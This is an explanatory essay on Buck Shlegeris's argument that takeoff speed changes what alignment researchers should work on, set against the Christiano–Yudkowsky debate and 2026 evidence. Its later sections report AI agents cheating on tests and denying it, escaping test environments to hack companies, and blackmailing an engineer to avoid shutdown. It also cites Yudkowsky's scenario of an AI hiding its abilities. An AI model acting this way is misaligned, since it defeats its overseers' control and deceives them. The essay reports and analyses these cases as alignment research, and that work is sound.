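# Buck Shlegeris on how takeoff speed changes work on AI existential risk

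## What takeoff speed means, and the dispute behind the post

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from moderately useful to far beyond human ability. Along the way, developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff speed means how abrupt this transition is, and especially the extent to which weaker AI has already changed the world by the time AGI arrives. When AGI will arrive is a separate question. Someone could consistently expect takeoff to last a weekend or a decade, whether they expect AGI quite soon or in fifty years.

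The people who care most about this worry about takeover risk, the risk that AI systems seize control from people. Takeover would be an existential catastrophe, and "x-risk" is the usual shorthand for any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work to prevent takeover is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. In April 2022, Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, published a short post arguing that the job of people worried about x-risk depends on takeoff speed. He wrote for readers who already knew what "slow takeoff" meant and had followed an argument about it between two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Newcomers need an explanation of both, especially because the word "slow" can be misleading.

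### Christiano's test

An older usage defines takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasts. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before working at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021), proposed a measure based on economic growth in a 2018 essay. He called a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

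If output grows by a fraction *g* each year and doubles in four years, then (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2, so *g* is about 0.19.

| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly the present. World output doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten. At the 3 to 4% a year that Christiano himself cited, the world economy grows 13 to 17% in four years. Even his *slow* scenario requires it to grow 100% in that time.

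A slow takeoff can also be over quickly. Suppose annual growth starts at an ordinary 4% and the rate then doubles each year, to 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128%. Output more than doubles in the four years before the final one, so this counts as a slow takeoff under the test, yet only five years separate a normal economy from one that more than doubles in a year. On Bostrom's scale that would be a moderate takeoff. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the same warning about its own chart of the two scenarios, where "slow" only means slower than "fast".

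The test rules out a sudden jump in growth. In Christiano's fast scenario, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expected years to pass between AI that brings about 50% growth and AI that brings 100%. Critics have since questioned whether output is a good measure and whether "takeoff speed" is even one thing.

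Christiano also drew the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that a slower takeoff means AI has a bigger impact *sooner*, because AI weaker than AGI would already be transforming things. Yudkowsky thought this framing disingenuous and pointed out that people who expect slow takeoffs usually also expect the large effects to arrive later. Both can be right, because Christiano was measuring back from the arrival of superintelligence and Yudkowsky was measuring forward from 2021.

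Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he thought the essay had been "pretty influential" in moving the community away from expecting a fast takeoff.

### The world just before AGI

It did not change Yudkowsky's view. He had already argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that takeoff would be sudden. His outlook had not softened by 2025, when MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 14 September 2021 he went through Christiano's essay section by section, typing objections as he read. He and Christiano then argued for about two hours in an online chat and posted the transcript that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

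Christiano expected the last years before AGI to look obviously strange. Bad coding assistants would give way to slightly less bad ones, and these would speed up programming a great deal "before the end times". Google alone might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He guessed that investment across the industry would reach trillions, and that revenues probably would too. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

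He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished version, and that a slightly worse AGI would be worth nearly as much as a real one, so somebody will build the worse one first and make a fortune from it. He applied this reasoning even to what Yudkowsky feared most, the runaway self-improvement that both men call "foom". If some system could foom in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could foom in a month, and that system would have foomed first.

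In Yudkowsky's picture of the same years, little changes while the economy grows at about 5% a year, and then everyone dies within seconds. He never expected a phase of 3,000% growth, and he complained that Christiano had attributed that expectation to his opponents.

He had several reasons. The one he returned to most often was that having most of a technology need not bring most of its effect. A chimpanzee's brain has nearly all the machinery of a human one, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's impact on the world. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions. He thought self-improvement works the same way. A tiny change in a nuclear pile's design can completely change its behaviour, because the reaction dies away if each neutron sets off an average of 0.999 others and grows without limit if it sets off 1.001.

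Other reasons concern the world outside the AI. Yudkowsky said that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars work, but an AI strong enough to kill everyone would not need their approval. A hostile AI would also hide its progress. If it could conceal 95% of what it was doing, it would wait, and if it was certain of concealing all of it, it would strike. In that case, its abilities could rise smoothly while outsiders saw no change until a sudden jump.

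Christiano had answers to the first group. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building tools, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused ability, whereas AI companies constantly select for usefulness and will not miss such gains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee case to a firm that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. The firm can go from no sales to millions overnight, but only because its boss overlooked something that most bosses don't. On self-improvement, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at it will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but asked how long before. He said that humans made that transition in an eyeblink on the timescale of evolution, and that AI might make it in a month or an hour.

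The two seem to disagree mainly about the length of that interval. Christiano means years when he says "before", because he expects heavy investment to produce every intermediate step. He attributed the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large lab entering a field that single programmers had worked in until then, and he thought nobody could succeed in the same way against an industry that had already spent trillions. Yudkowsky answered that inventors often make the decisive discovery just outside the area where the money is being spent. He said total spending on transport research would have been a poor guide to the Wright brothers' success.

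I think Yudkowsky puts too much weight on the chimpanzee example. It shows that a modest change in design can bring an enormous jump in ability, but it is little evidence of how often engineers who are looking for such jumps will miss the smaller ones that come first. His point about regulation is stronger, and it complicates Christiano's test. If governments hold back useful AI for long enough, output could fail to double in four years even though the technology had advanced as gradually as Christiano expected, and in that case the failed test would be evidence about regulation as much as about AI.

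Yudkowsky and Christiano had hoped to find something to bet on but mostly could not. Yudkowsky attributed this to both of them predicting the near future by extending straight lines, so that their forecasts agree until shortly before the end. He conceded that growth of 10% in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Christiano thought such a year was very likely to come before any catastrophe, though perhaps too late to help much.

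Views on takeoff speed were less one-sided than they appeared in the chat. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, a few points lower than before the debate.

The discussion of takeoff speed had always covered more than economic output. An earlier contributor to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, argued that in a gradual takeoff, "precursor" AI, very capable but not yet superhuman, would bring large economic and probably social changes before the danger arrived. Mass unemployment might come well before superhuman AI, and with it political unrest. Organisations set up now to deal with AI might not survive in a useful form, and today's policy work might be irrelevant by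 the time anyone needed it. It would therefore be hard to predict what the world will be like when researchers finally face AGI. Shlegeris commented on a draft.

### Shlegeris in early 2022

Shlegeris is now chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works mainly on reducing takeover risk. He has been there since mid-2021 and previously worked at MIRI, according to Redwood's profile *Buck Shlegeris*. When he wrote the post he was, by his own account, mostly persuaded that takeoff would be slow, but he had unknowingly kept picturing the arrival of AGI as if it would be fast. This had led him to talk past colleagues who had consistently reasoned from a slow takeoff.

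The misunderstanding showed up most clearly over a handful of research ideas in prosaic alignment, which assumes that developers will build AGI with methods much like today's machine learning. Most of these ideas address the problem of training and checking systems whose work people may not be able to judge without help.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the simplest. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The trained model tends to produce what its raters approve of.

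Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Christiano's own scheme. In the amplification step, a person splits up a question too hard to answer alone and gets help with the parts from copies of the current model. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give the same answers directly. The new model then becomes the helper in the next round.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than either of them. Proponents hope that the judge can recognise a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone, and that honest arguments will therefore win more often than dishonest ones.

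Adversarial training means repeatedly searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Redwood's first project used this method, and Shlegeris and his colleague Greenblatt discuss it with some embarrassment in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026. The team wanted a language model that would continue snippets of fan fiction without ever describing an injury. They trained a second model, a classifier, to catch bad continuations, and paid contractors to write passages that would slip past it. The contractors had a tool that showed which words the classifier was reacting to and suggested substitutes. The resulting classifier was somewhat harder to fool than one trained with standard methods, but far from reliable, and the team had to publish a correction because it had overstated the results in its first write-up.

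## Shlegeris's argument that the job depends on the speed

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about what the last years before AGI would look like. Five months after they posted their transcript, Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, considered what someone who fears an AI takeover should do in each case. The post is about 600 words long and does not use Christiano's growth test. Shlegeris uses a looser definition, in which takeoff is slow if AI short of AGI is already "a really big deal" when AGI arrives. That is enough for his argument, which depends on how many other people will by then have had a reason to work on AI's failures.

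### Two different jobs

In a fast takeoff, weaker AI does little in the world before AGI arrives, so it does little harm and nobody learns much from it. The risk of takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in April 2022, so people who weren't worried then get no new reason to worry. Companies also have few misbehaving products to fix. Shlegeris concludes that people motivated by x-risk should expect to do most of the alignment research that ever happens. They are then like researchers in an ordinary field, who want a technical problem solved and so try to solve it.

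In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem appear first in systems far too weak to take over anything. Companies whose products ignore instructions or mislead customers will want to fix them, and by then there will be many such companies, with far more researchers than the x-risk community has. Much of the work will therefore happen regardless of what anyone did in 2022. Shlegeris tells his readers, mostly people from the effective altruism movement, to predict which parts of the problem these companies will not take care of by default, and to help with those.

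Commenters disputed whether early failures would be so visible and whether industry would fix them. Some also doubted that the practical conclusion followed even if takeoff was slow.

Shlegeris describes work on AI risk in the slow case as "a weird collaboration across time" with the much larger group of AI researchers who will be in charge of aligning powerful systems once those exist. Most of them will not be longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future), and Shlegeris fears that they will be too incautious in some ways and plan too little in others. The collaboration is weird partly because someone working in 2022 can leave methods and results for these researchers but cannot ask them what they need. The most valuable thing to leave is something they would not have produced themselves.

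Shlegeris says that the choice of project depends on "sociological predictions" about "what things will be obvious to whom when". Suppose that models have some flaw that appears only when they work unsupervised for weeks. It might be obvious to the engineers but not to the executives who set the release date. Or it might become obvious to everybody, but only a year before AGI, which is too late to start research that takes five years. Someone who expected that second outcome would have a good reason to start early, whereas someone who expected the engineers to notice in time, and to have the authority to act, should probably work on something else.

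### What people will do anyway

Shlegeris illustrates this with adversarial training, IDA and debate. He used to think developers would use these methods only if alignment researchers invented them and argued for them. By April 2022 he thought developers would use simple versions of all three anyway. By the time a company is training a new model to answer questions, its staff will be used to asking the current model their own questions, so they will naturally ask it for help when they have to check the new model's answers. This is the core of IDA, and they could think of it without having read Christiano. Shlegeris later compared it to using Google, since he wouldn't think of judging an AI's factual claims without looking them up.

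He thought debate was similar, because setting two systems against each other is an obvious idea and easy to try. He also included adversarial training, which is a little awkward because Redwood had chosen that method for its first project.

On this view, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, had tried to work out "the natural limits of the things people will do", and had not thought of something others would have missed. Shlegeris summarized this in a slogan he admitted was slightly exaggerated: "IDA is futurism, not a proposal".

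The slogan leaves plenty of work to do, though it can sound dismissive. Anyone can use one model to check the next, but it is much harder to know what happens after twenty rounds, and whether each model passes on small errors that the people in charge can no longer see. A developer with a deadline may never investigate this. Shlegeris was unsure whether people would take these techniques to their limits, and said only that he would be surprised if they did not use them at all. If he is right, a researcher can contribute much more by finding out where the techniques stop working than by coming up with the idea.

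This could change priorities in research on human feedback. One possible project is to make human feedback more sample-efficient, so that models improve as much from fewer human ratings. Ratings cost money, so every company that trains models this way already has a reason to work on this. Another project is to find ways of overseeing AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. Companies have some reason to work on that too, but less, because they can still sell answers that are wrong in ways no customer can detect. By Shlegeris's reasoning, work on oversight would therefore add more than work on sample efficiency in a slow takeoff.

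Shlegeris cites a comment by Christiano as his favourite example of thinking on the margin. Christiano also applied it to his own career when discussing *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Leike argued that researchers could build a system good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, and go on from there, rather than having to solve alignment once and for all. Christiano agreed that this was extremely important, and added that it was a major reason his own work might not matter in the long term.

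He still saw several reasons to do alignment research in advance. AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become dangerous before they were useful, or they might be good at some parts of the research and bad at others. People might find it hard to tell whether an AI was making real progress, and would then need to be good at alignment themselves to know what to look for. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding more labour later can't speed it up. And if alignment turns out to be impossible, it is better to learn that while there is still time to avoid the dangerous kinds of AI. Christiano concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly.

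The later workers in this case are machines, but Christiano reasons about them much as Shlegeris reasons about industry. He asks what they will do badly or start too late, and each answer suggests a different project. He doesn't treat the likelihood that they will do most of the work as a reason to stop.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how takeoff speed can reverse a choice between two projects. A researcher can work on project A, which has a 0.4 chance of solving its problem, or on project B, which is harder and has a 0.2 chance. In a slow takeoff, industry would have a 0.9 chance of solving A's problem anyway and a 0.3 chance of solving B's. In a fast takeoff, industry would solve neither. A project's marginal value, meaning what it adds beyond what others would have done without it, is its chance of success multiplied by the chance that industry would have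 failed.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that industry fails, fast takeoff | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that industry fails, slow takeoff | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Marginal value, fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Marginal value, slow takeoff | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Project A is twice as good as B if takeoff is fast, while B is three and a half times as good as A if takeoff is slow. If the probability of a slow takeoff is *p*, A is worth 0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.04*p*, or 0.4 − 0.36*p*, and B is worth 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.14*p*, or 0.2 − 0.06*p*. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, and B is better when *p* is higher. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which happens to match this break-even point, so he would have had no reason to prefer either project.

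At that point each project is worth 0.16, but five-sixths of A's value comes from the fast takeoff, even though a slow takeoff is twice as likely. Extra work helps most where few other people are working. Someone who thinks takeoff will probably be slow can therefore still reasonably choose a project that is useful mostly if takeoff is fast.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, has the same structure but concerns the date of AGI instead of the speed of takeoff. Forethought recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and its "leverage", meaning how much a given strategy would achieve in that scenario.

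The result depends heavily on the forecast of what industry will do. If industry's chance of solving A's problem were 0.7 instead of 0.9, B would be the better choice only when the probability of a slow takeoff exceeded 91%. At 0.65 or below, B would never be better. Few people can forecast an industry's behaviour years ahead to within 0.2, so a researcher who follows Shlegeris's advice is often choosing based on a guess.

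Industry can also give a problem a lot of attention without solving it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research group FAR AI compared adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems harder to fool with inputs that cause them to fail, with designing alignment methods that still work when the systems are vulnerable. FAR AI preferred the second approach because few people were working on it, which is the kind of reason Shlegeris gives. But it also noted that machine learning researchers had given adversarial robustness a lot of attention and had made "only modest progress". The 0.9 in the example is the chance that industry solves the problem, so the right number may be much lower even when many people are working on it.

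The example also assumes that solving a problem is worth the same in both kinds of takeoff, which need not be true. Someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance in a fast takeoff, whatever researchers do, should give the fast column less weight. If a solution is worth twice as much in a slow takeoff as in a fast one, B becomes the better choice once a slow takeoff is more than 50% likely. If a solution is worth half as much in a slow takeoff, the threshold rises to 80%.

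Judging by Shlegeris's later thinking, the assumption that industry solves nothing in a fast takeoff is probably too strong. In early 2023 he described the period he was trying to make go well as one or two years long, starting when AI is not very important and ending with the economy doubling every month or so. That would probably fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet Shlegeris still assumed that the company building the AI would do the obvious things, such as using its existing models to check new ones, and he still judged research by whether it would improve on that default plan. So the advice to look for what others will miss can apply even without a slow takeoff, as long as somebody else is competent enough to do the easy parts. Takeoff speed affects how much they will get done, and in a very sudden takeoff that may be almost nothing.

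### What companies leave undone

Shlegeris's post gives little guidance on how to predict what industry will neglect. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) offers a more systematic answer. It was written for governments, international organisations and charitable foundations that might pay for alignment research, and it starts from the fact that alignment has commercial value. A system that does what its developer intends is both safer and a better product. The same technique often serves both purposes. For example, developers have used RLHF to make models better at summarising text and to make them refuse harmful requests.

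Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so a foundation that pays for that kind of alignment may only replace work a company would have done. Guest and colleagues recommend looking for work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. They think companies will neglect such work partly because a developer that spends heavily on it has less left for keeping up with its rivals. Progress on risk is also harder to see. People can quickly tell from use and benchmarks whether a model has become more capable, but there may be no clear sign that a catastrophe has become less likely. A developer may also capture much of the value of its AI while bearing only a small part of the harm from a disaster, although Guest and colleagues did not try to measure how much.

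Their examples include training systems not to seek more power than they need, detecting when a system starts to behave in a new way, and building models that show the most worrying failures so researchers can study them. Their reviewers sometimes disagreed with these choices.

This is close to Shlegeris's conclusion, but the reasoning rests on companies' incentives, not on takeoff speed. The difference matters because everyone at a company might understand a danger and still underspend on it for fear of falling behind. A researcher estimating numbers like the 0.9 and 0.3 in the worked example therefore has to predict both what people will notice, as Shlegeris says, and what they will have a reason to pay for. The second is probably easier to predict, since commercial incentives change more slowly than opinions about AI.

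Guest and colleagues also point out a possible harm that the worked example leaves out. Alignment work that makes AI more useful can bring in revenue, which pays for more capable and potentially more dangerous systems. They suggest that this may have happened with RLHF and GPT-4. If the effect is large enough, working on project A in a slow takeoff could do more harm than good, because its benefit there is only 0.04. But they also warn against putting everything into the most neglected work. As funders spend more, they use up the best opportunities, and the next best may also be quite useful to companies. Similarly, the calculation for projects A and B applies to one additional researcher. If a hundred people followed it, the hundredth might do better to work on A.

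### Reception

The post did fairly well on LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the forum where Shlegeris published it. Each year, LessWrong users vote on which older posts have proved valuable. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 5,330 posts appeared on the site in 2022 and 168 reached the final vote. Shlegeris's came 58th (listed as 57 because the count starts at zero), just outside the top 50 that the site singled out for special presentation. This is weak evidence that the argument is correct, because the vote measures how highly one community rated the post, and many of its members already took takeover risk seriously.

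Shlegeris was at first unsure how much this way of thinking had helped him. In early 2023 he guessed that thinking carefully about the arrival of AGI had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good, and certainly not vastly better. He thought that just doing good science on what happens inside neural networks would probably have worked about as well, and that he might decide a year later that he had been wasting his time.

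He was more confident when he reviewed the post itself. He called its point "really crucial", wrote that he "was correct to make it", and said it still explained many disagreements about AI safety. Another reviewer thought the point was underrated and complained that safety researchers "often do way dumber work" because they don't think about it enough.

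## Whether early failures become obvious and industry fixes them

Shlegeris's picture of a slow takeoff assumes that people will notice the failures of weak systems, and that the companies that fix those failures will learn something that still works on powerful systems. Several readers challenged these assumptions in comments on the post in April 2022, and enough has happened since to check some of their predictions.

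### Hidden problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed that in a slow takeoff many aspects of the alignment problem would show up well before AGI, but denied that this would make takeover risk more obvious. He argued that a company that finds a problem trains its system until the problem no longer shows, and that customers will pay the same for a system whose problems are hidden as for one whose problems are solved, because the two look the same. His main example was RLHF, in which raters can reward mistakes they fail to notice. Several large organisations had adopted it in the months before he wrote. He expected that, at any given time, the most successful-looking systems would be those whose training favoured hidden problems over visible ones.

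Shlegeris replied that people would notice anyway. He thought most machine learning researchers agreed that Facebook's newsfeed optimizes for clicks in a way users don't much like, and that these researchers knew this largely from using it. People who dealt with fairly smart AI every day would notice its slight misalignment in the same way, and small disasters would persuade others. He said many people had become more worried about AI takeover over the previous five years just from seeing what AI could do, even though they would never have said beforehand that it couldn't do those things.

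Wentworth thought the newsfeed supported his side. Users disliked an algorithm that optimized for clicks, so Facebook, as he remembered it, switched to another measure. Echo chambers last longer because users think their own feeds are fine, but people can still see that echo chambers are bad for others and press Facebook to change them. The problems that remain are those nobody notices or nobody traces to the algorithm. Fixing visible problems may even create problems of this kind. In Wentworth's view, Facebook had responded to misinformation by promoting an official account of events that was itself often wrong, and few people can spot an error that most official sources repeat.

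This is hard to answer with examples, since any problem that someone can name is no longer hidden. But Wentworth claimed both that companies leave hidden problems in place and that takeover risk will therefore never look much more obvious. Even if the first claim is true, the second is false if visible problems arise faster than companies can remove them.

### Patches, and agents that come late

Donald Hobson, another commenter, accepted that industry would work on its failures but argued that this work could still be useless for AGI. He imagined a programmer training a self-driving car in simulation. The car keeps finding ways to score well while driving badly, and the programmer keeps adjusting the scoring, until there are 1,001 patches and the car behaves reasonably most of the time. One patch might be a slight preference for looking at street signs, which doesn't help with any other kind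 of AI. The general strategy of patching until things work doesn't help much either. Hobson then imagined an economy full of such systems as AGI approaches. In this scenario, takeoff is slow and industry has done an enormous amount of work, but none of it carries over to AGI.

Another commenter hoped that some failures would be clear to everyone and have no hacky solution, in which case companies would have to look for a fundamental one. The commenter didn't want to rely on this.

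Ryan Greenblatt, now Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood, argued in 2022 that industry's work would help only if goal-directed systems, meaning systems that plan and act towards some outcome, appeared early. If companies spend years selling agents that run projects by themselves, their engineers will see agents cut corners or resist correction, and will have time to practise on the kind of system that could eventually take over. If the AI transforming the economy instead consists mostly of tools that answer questions and make predictions, and goal-directed systems come only shortly before AGI, the engineers' experience will be with a different kind of system, even though economic growth could look the same in both cases.

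By 2026 companies were selling agents widely, so the world looks more like the first case. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late-2025 essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, gives a reason for doubt. It distinguishes a model that slips into a bad character learned from its training text from an agent that coherently pursues its own goals over a long period. Developers had met the first many times but hardly ever the second, because they did little training on tasks such as running a business for months. The essay's author had earlier put the chance of catastrophe from that kind of training at 20 to 25%, higher than for any other source of misalignment listed, and still considered it the most worrying. Agents have become much more capable since then, but a system that works on a task for a day doesn't necessarily have lasting goals of its own.

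### Whose research counts

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, objected to the post's other claim, that people motivated by x-risk would do most alignment research in a fast takeoff. He wrote that other people were already doing most of it, by most reasonable definitions, and he thought it reflected poorly on the community that so many members assumed otherwise.

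He anticipated two narrower definitions. One counts only research motivated by x-risk, which makes the claim circular. The other counts only research likely to work on superintelligent systems, but nobody knew which research that was, and Krueger thought the community had been almost completely dismissive of methods that looked hacky. This also answers Hobson, who assumed that patches don't carry over.

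When another commenter asked for examples of good alignment research by people without this motivation, nobody in the discussion offered any. Whether Krueger is right still depends largely on what counts as alignment research. If it includes making AI systems harder to fool, he is clearly right, because mainstream researchers had studied that problem heavily for years. If it means overseeing systems whose work no human can check, the field in 2022 was small, and many of its best-known members, including Christiano, were worried about takeover.

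Krueger's objection matters most for someone who expects a fast takeoff. If others already do most of the useful work, that person can't simply pick the most important technical problem. They have to ask what others will neglect, which Shlegeris advised only for a slow takeoff.

### What people could see by late 2026

Users have noticed AI agents misbehaving. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of such incidents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user had asked, 17% involve destructive actions, and a language model that sorted the reports rated 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people who post on GitHub notice more than most customers do. Only 15 reports concern hidden backdoors, which could be because agents rarely plant them or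 because users rarely find them.

Outside testers have also started to publish figures. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

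The high figures fit poorly with Wentworth's expectation that companies would keep working on a visible problem until it disappeared, since companies were still selling models that cheated in more than half of these runs. The low figures are harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have taught its model not to cheat, or only to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers catch. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't simply train on them, but a model could still behave better whenever a situation resembles a test.

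Some failures went well beyond cheating. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, InternetUA reports. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, and how members of Congress then demanded urgent action. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered another case, from a British safety evaluation in August, for Scientific American's general readership.

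Governments have responded too. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In the United States, the magazine Reason reported in November that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. The European plan is closer to what Shlegeris predicted because it followed particular failures. A politician might support the American bill for other reasons, such as how capable AI had become, though Shlegeris had also mentioned that as a source of worry.

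Takeover risk almost certainly looks more obvious in late 2026 than it did in April 2022, but partly because some people deliberately set out to demonstrate it. In 2025 Anthropic put models in a fictional company, where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Shlegeris had expected ordinary use and small accidents to persuade people. In this case people who were already worried built the demonstration, and policymakers might have learned less without them.

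Wentworth's other claim, that companies leave the hidden problems in place, has held up better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that these models are becoming harder to oversee. Earlier that year, it tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The testers caught the cheating, but anyone relying on the models' own accounts would have missed much of it.

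*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a similar point from inside a company. The misbehaving models that developers had found by then were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning in readable text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a reason to expect models to do this less. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. This means at least one company is looking for problems its customers can't see.

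### What companies did about it

Anthropic also tried to fix the behavior in the blackmail case and described its attempts in detail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the behavior to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, but the models misbehaved when working as agents with tools.

As Hobson would have predicted, the team first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test, kept responses in which the AI resisted temptation, and trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate them. This helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the AI also explained its values worked far better. The team then tried conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI itself has nothing to gain. The table shows how often the model misbehaved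 in the test scenarios after each kind of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training added | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with good reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with good reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

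The last two rows look equally good, but the model trained on advice did better in a separate set of automated audits, and it was trained on far less text. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

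This is probably the best evidence for Wentworth and Hobson's view in any company's own documents. A developer that looked only at the test would have seen misbehaviour fall to 1% and might have stopped there. Kutasov and colleagues warn about this, because such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic also used this kind of data to train two models it released. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

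In the same work, a company noticed that its patch had not fixed the underlying problem and found a better approach, a step missing from Hobson's story. It is uncertain how much better the new approach is. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Fixes seem to generalize best when people can already measure the failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, and had them devise training methods to reduce each one. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours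 each. Hobson's patches would have failed at least some of these checks. But the study deliberately left out problems where nobody can easily judge success, such as overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseer. If AI agents can fix measurable failures this easily, a researcher who follows Shlegeris's advice has even more reason to work on the failures that are hard to measure.

### IDA, debate and adversarial training

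Shlegeris expected developers to use simple versions of all three methods anyway. He was right about IDA, at least at Anthropic, which now routinely uses current models to check new ones. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on work there, reports that Claude does most of the transcript reading and runs automated audits to find and measure misalignment. AI models also help make the training data. In the advice experiment, Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, and omitting only that step raised the misbehaviour rate from 1% to 19%.

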